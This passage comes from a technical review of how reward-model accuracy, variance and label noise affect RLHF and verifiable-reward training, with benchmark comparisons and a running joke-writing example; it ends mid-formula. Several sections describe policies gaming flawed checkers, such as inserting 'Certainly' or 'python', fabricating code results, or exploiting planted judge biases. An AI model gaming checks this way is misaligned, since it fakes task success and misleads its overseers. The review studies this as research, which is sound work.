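Flipped labels are also a fairly mild form of error, since they weaken what a reward model learns without teaching it any particular bias. Wen and colleagues also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data, which reduces the risk that the reward model will reward length. Some pairs of proxy and gold models still performed worse than would be expected from random noise. Gold reward hardly fell, even under heavy best-of-N optimisation, when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped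 labels. When a model trained with 15% flipped labels served as gold, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, including some with similar accuracy to those in the first case.

### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues used the same reward models and policies to test different ways of measuring accuracy. Building the test set from the policy's own outputs raised the PPO correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, a change within the margin of error, and lowered the best-of-N correlation from 0.75 to 0.64. They concluded that on-policy test pairs may be unnecessary.

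The quality of the paired responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test pairs combined a top-ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-N, pairs of a middling and a poor response were more predictive. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so more of its outputs are near the top of the gold ranking, where the reward model must distinguish good responses from very good ones. A team training a joke writer with PPO should therefore test its reward model on pairs of good and passable jokes.

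Test prompts should also resemble the training prompts. As GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results weakened steadily, while the correlation with best-of-N results was less affected. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues think different kinds of prompts may influence each other during PPO.

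Ranking more responses to each prompt helps a little. With two responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.64 for both best-of-N and PPO. With five responses, which form ten pairs, it rose to 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO, and the best of several other ranking measures reached 0.68 and 0.69. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. But comparisons cost money, and when Wen and colleagues fixed the number of noisy comparisons instead, extra responses per prompt still helped best-of-N, though the gains shrank quickly, and did not significantly help PPO.

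Expected calibration error compares the win rates implied by a reward model's score gaps with the actual win rates. It barely predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen and colleagues worked with much smaller models on a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, all based on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. They stopped the training at different points to get reward models of different accuracy. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, and scored the results with three separate evaluator models.

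| Task | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

In all three tasks, and for all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of "moderate" accuracy. The main text gives no figure for "moderate" and presents the results as three-dimensional surfaces, but the range of accuracies tested puts it somewhere between guessing and 69% for relevance. Every reward model in the study was inaccurate by the standards of a mathematics checker, so the result does not suggest that a 90% accurate reward model would be worse than a 70% accurate one.

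The evaluators were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test. Measured against the dataset's labels, they were wrong between 22% and 30% of the time, which could easily change which of several similar policies ranks first. This problem does not arise in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, where the gold model defines quality and so cannot be wrong.

Picking out the top policy also favours moderately accurate reward models. Suppose accuracy made no difference above some minimum, and ten reward models passed it. The most accurate would produce the best policy only one time in ten, so the best policy would nearly always come from a less accurate one, and this pattern would probably recur across tasks and policy sizes. To show that moderate accuracy is really best, researchers would need repeated runs in which policy quality reliably declines near the top of the accuracy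 range.

Accuracy also changed with the amount of reward-model training, which affects the scores in other ways. For instance, a reward model that has trained for longer may spread its scores more widely. Chen and colleagues compared the rewards that policies received from the best-performing and the most accurate reward models. The best-performing one gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, but less variable ones for factuality. They measured this variability over the course of training, which is different from reward variance within a prompt. They also stopped any run whose KL divergence passed a threshold, so policies may have trained for different lengths of time depending on the reward model.

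Chen and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting and acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture. Their experiments support the claim that the most accurate reward model available is not always the best choice, but are weak evidence that moderate accuracy is itself an advantage.

### Reward variance and accuracy in training runs

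Razin and colleagues designed their reward models to differ in variance as well as accuracy. Their gold reward was ArmoRM, an open reward model, and their policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B. They trained five proxies on the same prompts with different mixtures of response pairs. One proxy was trained only on pairs from the policy itself, and another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The gold model labelled all the pairs.

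A sixth reward model multiplies the gold reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This leaves every ranking intact, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the policy gets almost no signal on those prompts.

Razin and colleagues trained the policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output with others sampled for the same prompt. They sampled two outputs per prompt, so the gap between the two scores determined the strength of the update. Before training, they put all the reward models' scores on a common scale.

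| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gold reward gained in one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
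| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

The ranks in the last column follow from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report, since only one order of the six reward models fits all the correlations. Of the five proxies, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy came last, behind even the artificially flattened reward. Anyone choosing among the five by off-policy accuracy would have picked it.

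The increase in gold reward after one epoch had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. The negative figure depends heavily on the sixth reward model, which was built to have perfect accuracy and very low variance. Among the five trained proxies, on-policy accuracy and variance have a correlation above 0.99, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Without the sixth model, both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the increase in gold reward. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship with accuracy depends on which reward models an experiment includes.

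Six reward models are also very few for a correlation. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around −0.28 runs from −0.89 to 0.69. Four variations of the experiment, all with the smaller Pythia-1B and again with six reward models each, gave less dramatic results:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
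| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different reward scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

On-policy accuracy correlates weakly and positively with improvement in all four variations, and in one it predicts improvement better than variance does. The average of variance and accuracy is a better predictor than on-policy accuracy in every experiment, usually by a lot, except where fine-tuning on UltraFeedback had made the reward models' variances more similar.

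Razin and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the gold reward. For the first couple of epochs, its gold reward rose more slowly than that of policies trained on some of the proxies, because the gold model gave its outputs fairly similar scores. With longer training, the policies trained on proxies lost their advantage. Their gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes declined, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

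### Different policies, different best reward models

The flattened reward model shows that low variance can slow training, but no developer would choose it. Razin and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that is closer to the choice a real team faces. They used each of four publicly available reward models to train six policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families.

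The best reward model changed with the policy. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave the largest gain in gold reward, narrowly ahead of RM-Tulu-V2-8B. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best, with a gain of 0.32 against 0.28 for the runner-up. For the developer's own instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best and RM-Tulu-V2-8B came last. Some other differences were within the noise, especially when Razin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GRPO.

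In these runs, accuracy was a useful guide to policy quality when measured on the policy's own outputs. The reward model with the highest or joint-highest on-policy accuracy produced the best policy in four of the six cases, and in another its policy was nearly as good as the best. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest off-policy accuracy in every case but produced the best policy only once.

Two of the reward models illustrate the same point. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Gemma-2B were almost equally accurate on UltraFeedback pairs, at 80.2% and 80.0%. On outputs from Pythia-1B, their accuracy was 70.0% and 63.9%, and they raised the gold reward by 0.176 and 0.108 respectively. RM-Gemma-2B also had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest increase in its own score. The high variance made the policy learn quickly, but much of what it learned did not raise the gold reward.

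### Why the results differ

The different ranges of accuracy make these experiments easier to reconcile. Wen and colleagues flipped labels to produce reward models that ranged from clean to badly degraded, and accuracy predicts outcomes well across a wide range. The five proxies of Razin and colleagues spanned only seven points of on-policy accuracy. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome over a wide range, the standard correction for a restricted range lowers the correlation to about 0.49 among candidates with half that spread in accuracy, and to 0.27 among those with a quarter of it. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in two further sets of reward models, made without flipping labels. Accuracy correlated much less with best-of-N results among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among those built on different language models. They suggest this may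 be because the former were so alike.

The length of training also matters. Razin and colleagues' correlations are for the gain after one epoch, which in their software covers only half of the training prompts. At that stage, the gain depends heavily on how fast the policy learns, which variance affects. Over a longer run, the policy has time to learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so accuracy should matter more. Wen and colleagues optimised harder, with 1,280 samples per prompt for best-of-N and no KL penalty for PPO. Best-of-N also ignores the size of score gaps, which helps to explain why its results correlate more strongly with accuracy.

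Wen and colleagues found little benefit from using on-policy test pairs, whereas Razin and colleagues found that off-policy accuracy could be badly misleading. The results probably differ because Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which damages a reward model's judgement of all outputs alike and so shows up on almost any test set. Razin and colleagues trained their proxies on different kinds of output, which raised on-policy accuracy while lowering off-policy accuracy. A team comparing a reward model trained on Reddit jokes with one trained on its own policy's jokes is in the same situation as Razin and colleagues, and should test both models on jokes from its policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) takes up both groups' findings in checking its benchmark against trained policies.

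### Gold models and human taste

None of these three studies tested jokes or stories as a separate category. In fiction, Raychev and colleagues found the same early gains and late reversals with a learned gold model as the judge. But a gold model's scores can differ from readers' judgement in ways that experiments of this kind cannot detect.

Gold and proxy models may share mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a finite network to capture. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the gold model, proxies and policy all started from the same Llama model. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate a certain style of joke, the policy can drift towards it while both scores rise, and the experiment will record an improvement.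 Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

A proxy that agrees closely with a gold model can still often disagree with readers. The fiction gold model of Raychev and colleagues matched 79% of the Reddit votes. A proxy that agreed with it on 90% of story pairs could match anywhere from 69% to 89% of the votes, depending on whether its disagreements with the gold model added mistakes or corrected them.

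Gao and colleagues also note that their experiments omit a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between people's labels and what they want. A rater working quickly might prefer a joke that merely sounds witty to a plainer one that would make a friend laugh. A gold model trained on such choices treats them as correct, so a policy that learns to sound witty will score well.

Finally, a gold model of this kind scores each output separately, without accounting for what the reader has already seen. A pun gets as much gold reward the hundredth time as the first, so a policy that put one excellent pun in every answer could keep a high score long after readers stopped finding it funny.

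## Experiments that add errors to the reward

The experiments in the previous section used a gold model's scores as a stand-in for real quality. Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test because researchers know the right answers. They can make a chosen share of the rewards wrong, train a policy on them and measure its true accuracy. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a checker scores each output 1 or 0.

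In spring 2026, Zhu and Kang published *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye published *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. The titles suggest opposite conclusions, partly because the experiments added different kinds of error. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

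### Random errors

Suppose a checker passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and chance alone decides which answers it gets wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of training then depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's index:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR} = 0.7-0.4 = 0.3$$

If a checker passes 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and 30% of the policy's answers are good, it passes 49 of every 100 answers, 21 good and 28 bad. Although most of the passed answers are bad, training still favours good answers, because their average reward is 0.7 and that of bad answers is 0.4. This gap, $J$, is 0.3, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. If the checker also passed 70% of bad answers, $J$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. If it passed 80% of them, training would make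 the policy worse.

For GRPO, Rad and colleagues derive how the probability $p$ of a bad answer changes over time. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so any positive $J$ drives bad answers towards zero. In this theory, random errors slow training without changing where it ends. A KL penalty alters that, because the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and a smaller $J$ pulls less.

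If a coin toss breaks ties, the checker's pairwise accuracy, the probability that it ranks a good answer above a bad one, is $(1+J)/2$. This is 65% for the example checker, and an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a $J$ of 0.5. If jokes were simply good or bad and all errors were random, either of the team's two reward models could train a good joke writer, and the better one would need roughly 60% as much training as the other.

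Rad and colleagues tested the threshold on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They trained on 10,239 problems with groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 test problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Good programs passed | Bad programs passed | Problems solved after training |
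|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory well. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the policies trained on noisy rewards were still behind, so they do not show that these policies eventually catch up.

Of the two checkers with a $J$ of 0.3, the strict one did better. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can explain this. At a success rate of 13%, rewards from the strict checker have a standard deviation of about 0.19, against 0.44 for the lenient one, so the same $J$ initially produces a training signal more than twice as strong with the strict checker. A joke judge that rarely approves anything may therefore be more useful than a lenient one with the same $J$, at least while good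 jokes are rare.

Plesner and colleagues studied how random errors average out. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of outputs. A reversal flips the sign of each output's advantage, so with 30% noise the average update keeps its direction and 40% of its strength. The final score stayed within about 1 percentage point of clean training up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

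Reversing the results of individual outputs did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At 10% noise, the model's best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. This is probably partly because a single false pass in a group of wrong programs gets a large positive advantage, while reversing every result in the group leaves all its rewards equal and provides no training signal.

### Wrong answer keys

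The errors in those experiments changed each time a problem appeared, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key stays wrong. Zhu and Kang studied this persistent kind of error by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on wrong answers it had produced.

Zhu and Kang started from an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers differed from the key only in notation. They removed these using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. A model trained only on these problems scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than one trained on correct labels. Averaged over their mathematics benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. They found no safe level of wrong labels and report measurable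 drops at 20–30%. Five modified training algorithms, tested with 50% wrong labels, did not recover the lost points.

They also tested natural human errors. Two people independently corrected and checked 600 database questions from a public training set and found mistakes in 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected versions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals.

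Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 problems. For a share of the problems, they replaced the right answer with the model's most frequent wrong one. In most settings, results stayed close to those from training on correct answers when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse at 50% and above.

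Both groups used plausible mistakes from the policy itself, so the difference between random and systematic errors does not explain their disagreement. The check for accidentally correct labels may explain a little of it. If 16% of Rahman and colleagues' wrong labels were also accidentally correct, their nominal 30% noise would be about 25%. The choice of model matters at high noise levels, but Zhu and Kang's model belongs to the same maths-trained Qwen family that tolerated so much noise in the other study.

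The two groups seem to differ mainly in what they count as robust. If the loss that Zhu and Kang measured grows evenly between 10% and 100% noise, it is about 3 points at 30% noise. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a small maths-trained Qwen model gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from only eight correctly labelled problems. A loss of 3 points is small compared with that gain, so it can reasonably count as "close to clean".

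But much of such a gain may not come from correct labels. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding their model only for using the required answer format worked at least as well as training it on entirely wrong labels. The 9.8 points therefore better measure what correct labels contribute, and 10% noise removes about 15% of that contribution.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between model families to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. Llama fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as right ones, and its reasoning often did not support its answers. After further training on mathematical text and worked solutions, a small Llama model could learn even with 70% of labels wrong. How many bad labels a model trained to write jokes can tolerate may likewise depend on how much it learned about jokes beforehand.

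### Labels the policy can and cannot reach

A wrong answer in the answer key can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise every output gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of wrong label "active" and the second "inactive" in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*

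The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems. Unreachable labels replaced the correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, while reachable labels replaced them with wrong answers it had just produced. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8 before this training.

| Share of wrong labels | Unreachable | Reachable |
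|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The policy gained 11 points when 90% of the labels were unreachable, even though it had only 80 useful problems, but it ended up worse than it started when 90% were reachable. At noise levels between 30% and 70%, the kind of label made little difference to mathematics scores. It mattered more on three broader tests of science and general knowledge, where the average at 50% noise was 57.2 with unreachable labels and 49.1 with reachable ones.

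The policy also improved at first on problems with wrong labels, because the methods it learned from correctly labelled problems helped there too. Yang and colleagues used this to repair labels during training. When the policy's most common answer to a problem stayed the same and became more frequent, they replaced the label with that answer, which raised the mathematics score at 50% reachable noise from 35.5 to 41.9. This method has no obvious equivalent in humour, where a joke that the policy keeps repeating is more likely to be a cliché than a good joke.

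### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built checkers with specific flaws and used them to train two models on long sums with decimals. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, respectively, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

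The policy that learned to include "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic, but once nearly every answer earned full reward, the reward no longer pushed it to improve. The other policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues attribute such differences to how often the rewarded habit appears at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany right or wrong answers. Rare habits that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared.

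The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the outcome. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low caused training to plateau. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer mistakes at the start but trained a worse policy. Rejecting good answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. One checker rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

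Real checkers also have persistent errors, but policies do not always exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines such errors in a widely used set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, incomplete tests of this kind raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. The review also describes an experiment with eight biases planted in a language-model judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

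Accuracy well above chance therefore does not guarantee progress. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the answers were right, 81% accuracy would mean a $J$ of 0.62, which should be more than enough for the policy to improve if errors were random. The errors probably either were not random or became more common as the policy changed.

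### Wrong labels in preference data

Wen and colleagues introduced errors artificially by flipping labels (see the previous section). HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, is a much-discussed case of errors in real preference data. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair four times. Of 76,256 training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 51,714 and disagreed with it on 20,938, or 27%. Its judgments were evenly split on another 2,368. The remaining pairs had a toxic preferred response, two identical responses or an empty response.

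Liu and colleagues then trained two models with DPO on the original and the cleaned data. With the cleaned data, the average score on a mixed test set rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for one model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for the other. The scores came from a reward model, Starling-34B, which may share some of GPT-4's preferences. The comparison also does not separate the effect of changing labels from that of removing faulty pairs.

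The 27% of human labels that GPT-4 disagreed with were not necessarily wrong. GPT-4 was instructed to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, which the original raters may not have done. The disagreement also varied a lot between parts of the data. Among test pairs where GPT-4 had a clear preference, it reversed 24% of the labels in one set about helpfulness and 45% in another. Such a difference could come from careless raters or from pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality.

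### From answer keys to jokes and stories

None of these experiments trained a policy to write jokes or stories, and their implications for such tasks depend on why a label or score is wrong. Suppose each reader picks the funnier joke of a pair 65% of the time and errs independently. The majority vote of 11 readers is then right 85% of the time, and that of 101 readers is almost always right. If all the readers instead prefer longer jokes, and this misleads them on the same 35% of pairs, the majority vote is still right only 65% of the time, regardless of the number of readers.

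A reward model trained on many labels can similarly average out independent errors, but its biases remain. If it overrates jokes that open with "So there I was", the policy can add those words to good and bad jokes, much as it did with "Certainly". Overrating jokes that explain their own punchline rewards a habit that makes the jokes worse.

The distinction between reachable and unreachable labels applies only partly to reward models. A wrong answer in a maths answer key rewards only outputs that match it. A reward model generalises from its training pairs, so a wrong label on a pair of Reddit jokes that the policy would never write can still change the scores of jokes it does write.

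Differences in taste, which a later section measures, are distinct from labelling errors. Suppose 60% of readers laugh only at puns and 40% only at deadpan jokes. If a programmer treats the minority's choices as noise, the "checker" passes 60% of puns and 40% of deadpan jokes, giving a $J$ of 0.2. Under the theory of Rad and colleagues, a policy trained long enough without a KL penalty will write only puns. Each joke will get more laughs on average than in an even mix, but 40% of readers will never laugh. Collecting more labels from the same audience would not help, because the minority's labels are not mistakes.

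## Comparisons of benchmark scores with trained policies

Most developers download a reward model, usually choosing it by its score on a public accuracy benchmark. This works only if the ranking of reward models on the benchmark resembles the ranking of the policies they would train. Since 2024, several groups have found that the two rankings match closely for best-of-N but much less closely for reinforcement learning, where most of the evidence comes from comparisons of fewer than 20 reward models each.

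### What the benchmarks contain

RewardBench, which Lambert and others released in 2024, was the first widely used test of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

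The new benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". It excludes questions of taste by design, because human preferences are subjective. When a prompt asks for a piece of writing, the rejected responses answer a slightly different request, so a reward model can pass without distinguishing lively prose from dull. The ties category is the closest to humour. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model does well if it scores them all above the wrong ones, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. A request for a joke also has many acceptable answers, but some are much funnier than others.

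Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used labels from people instead. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The most accurate reward model they tested matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of large language models used as judges matched 68.6%. On votes like these, the 65% accuracy of the reward model in the joke-writing example would be close to the best available.

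### Best-of-N follows the benchmark more closely than PPO

*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on tasks that included mathematics, programming, factual questions and general chat. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-16 results. The experiment needed a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between.

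The results with PPO were different. Seventeen reward models were each used to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Nine of them shared the policy's lineage and had been trained on similar prompts and correctly labelled data. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. On the original RewardBench, which uses two-way choices, the same nine ranged from 76% to 86%, so a ten-point difference in pairwise accuracy made almost no difference to the trained policy.

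The other eight reward models change the correlation dramatically. Three had learned from deliberately reversed labels, and five did not match the policy's lineage or its training prompts. The published scores for each run give these correlations:

| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark and best-of-N | Benchmark and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| Matched and reversed-label | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
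| Matched and mismatched | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Across all 17 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the quality of the PPO-trained policies. One reversed-label model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered its policy's score to 38.0, accounts for most of that correlation. Without it, the correlation for the remaining 16 is 0.21. Among the 14 reward models that a developer might seriously consider, higher benchmark scores went with worse policies.

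The similar scores for the nine matched models probably reflect a ceiling, since a policy trained directly on the same preference data with DPO scored about the same (60.3). *RewardBench 2* also reports the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which hides any later decline. If weaker reward models lead to earlier overoptimisation, as Gao and colleagues found, reporting the best checkpoint removes much of the difference between them.

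### Reward models from the policy's own lineage

The negative correlation among the 14 comes mainly from three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and the policy, Tulu 3 8B, were fine-tuned differently from the same base model. The three reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, between 69.5 and 72.6, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point.

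Among runs with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, a reward model built on Tulu scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it scored 60.4. Two reward models built on Llama scored higher on the benchmark, at about 72, but their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. The gap remained at a second setting of the KL penalty. A mismatch in training prompts lowered policy scores less. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on another dataset produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

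The Llama-based reward models gave the best results of all 17 in best-of-N with the starting policy, so they could judge its outputs well enough. Their weakness appeared only under PPO, which also uses the size of score gaps and gradually changes the outputs to be scored. *RewardBench 2* does not establish which of these caused the weakness. It found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so a Llama-based one may reward habits that suit Llama better than Tulu. All the runs used one starting policy, and without a matching experiment on a Llama policy, it is hard to say how general the effect is.

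Whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family seems to matter less when training uses only the reward model's ranking of responses. Frick and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, using reward models to pick the preferred response. Training with Skywork's reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did not improve the policy, while training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family clearly improved it.

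For PPO, *RewardBench 2* recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. A team training a model to write jokes could build its reward model on the same fine-tuned model it plans to train, using whichever preference data and settings have worked best elsewhere.

### Asking people to judge the trained models

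The experiment by Frick and colleagues comes closest of these studies to the question of taste, because people judged the trained policies. The team sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and nine reward models each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the team paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with a rejected response from a randomly chosen rank, then used these pairs to train one model with DPO. The nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

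The best of the nine trained models scored 1,216 on the Arena's scale and the worst scored 1,172, compared with 1,178 for the model they all started from. At those scores, the best would beat the starting model in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The model trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

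Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the results. For training, the ability to judge individual answers is apparently much more useful than the ability to rank chatbots.

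Reward models' accuracy on tasks with checkable answers predicted the trained policies' performance less well than their accuracy on votes did, and mathematics was the most informative single subject. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' performance. This may be weak evidence about RewardBench as a whole, because the team chose its nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which left only a narrow range to compare.

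The 0.77 result also comes from trying dozens of combinations of metrics and prompt categories on only nine models. If 50 independent metrics had no real connection with the outcome, the chance of at least one reaching 0.77 by luck would be about one in three. Luck is a less likely explanation here because accuracy is the most obvious metric to try. But for the nine matched reward models in *RewardBench 2*, accuracy on the same human votes has a correlation of only 0.12 with PPO results. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the PPO policies were evaluated with automated tests instead of human votes and had reached a ceiling.

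### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

A benchmark can also mislead if its pairs are too easy to tell apart. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in mathematics, where disagreements over taste could not affect the results. It compared 16 ways of building a benchmark, using 14 public reward models and two policies.

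They first measured how far each reward model's scores diverged from the truth as best-of-N sampling considered more candidates, up to 1,024 per problem:

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

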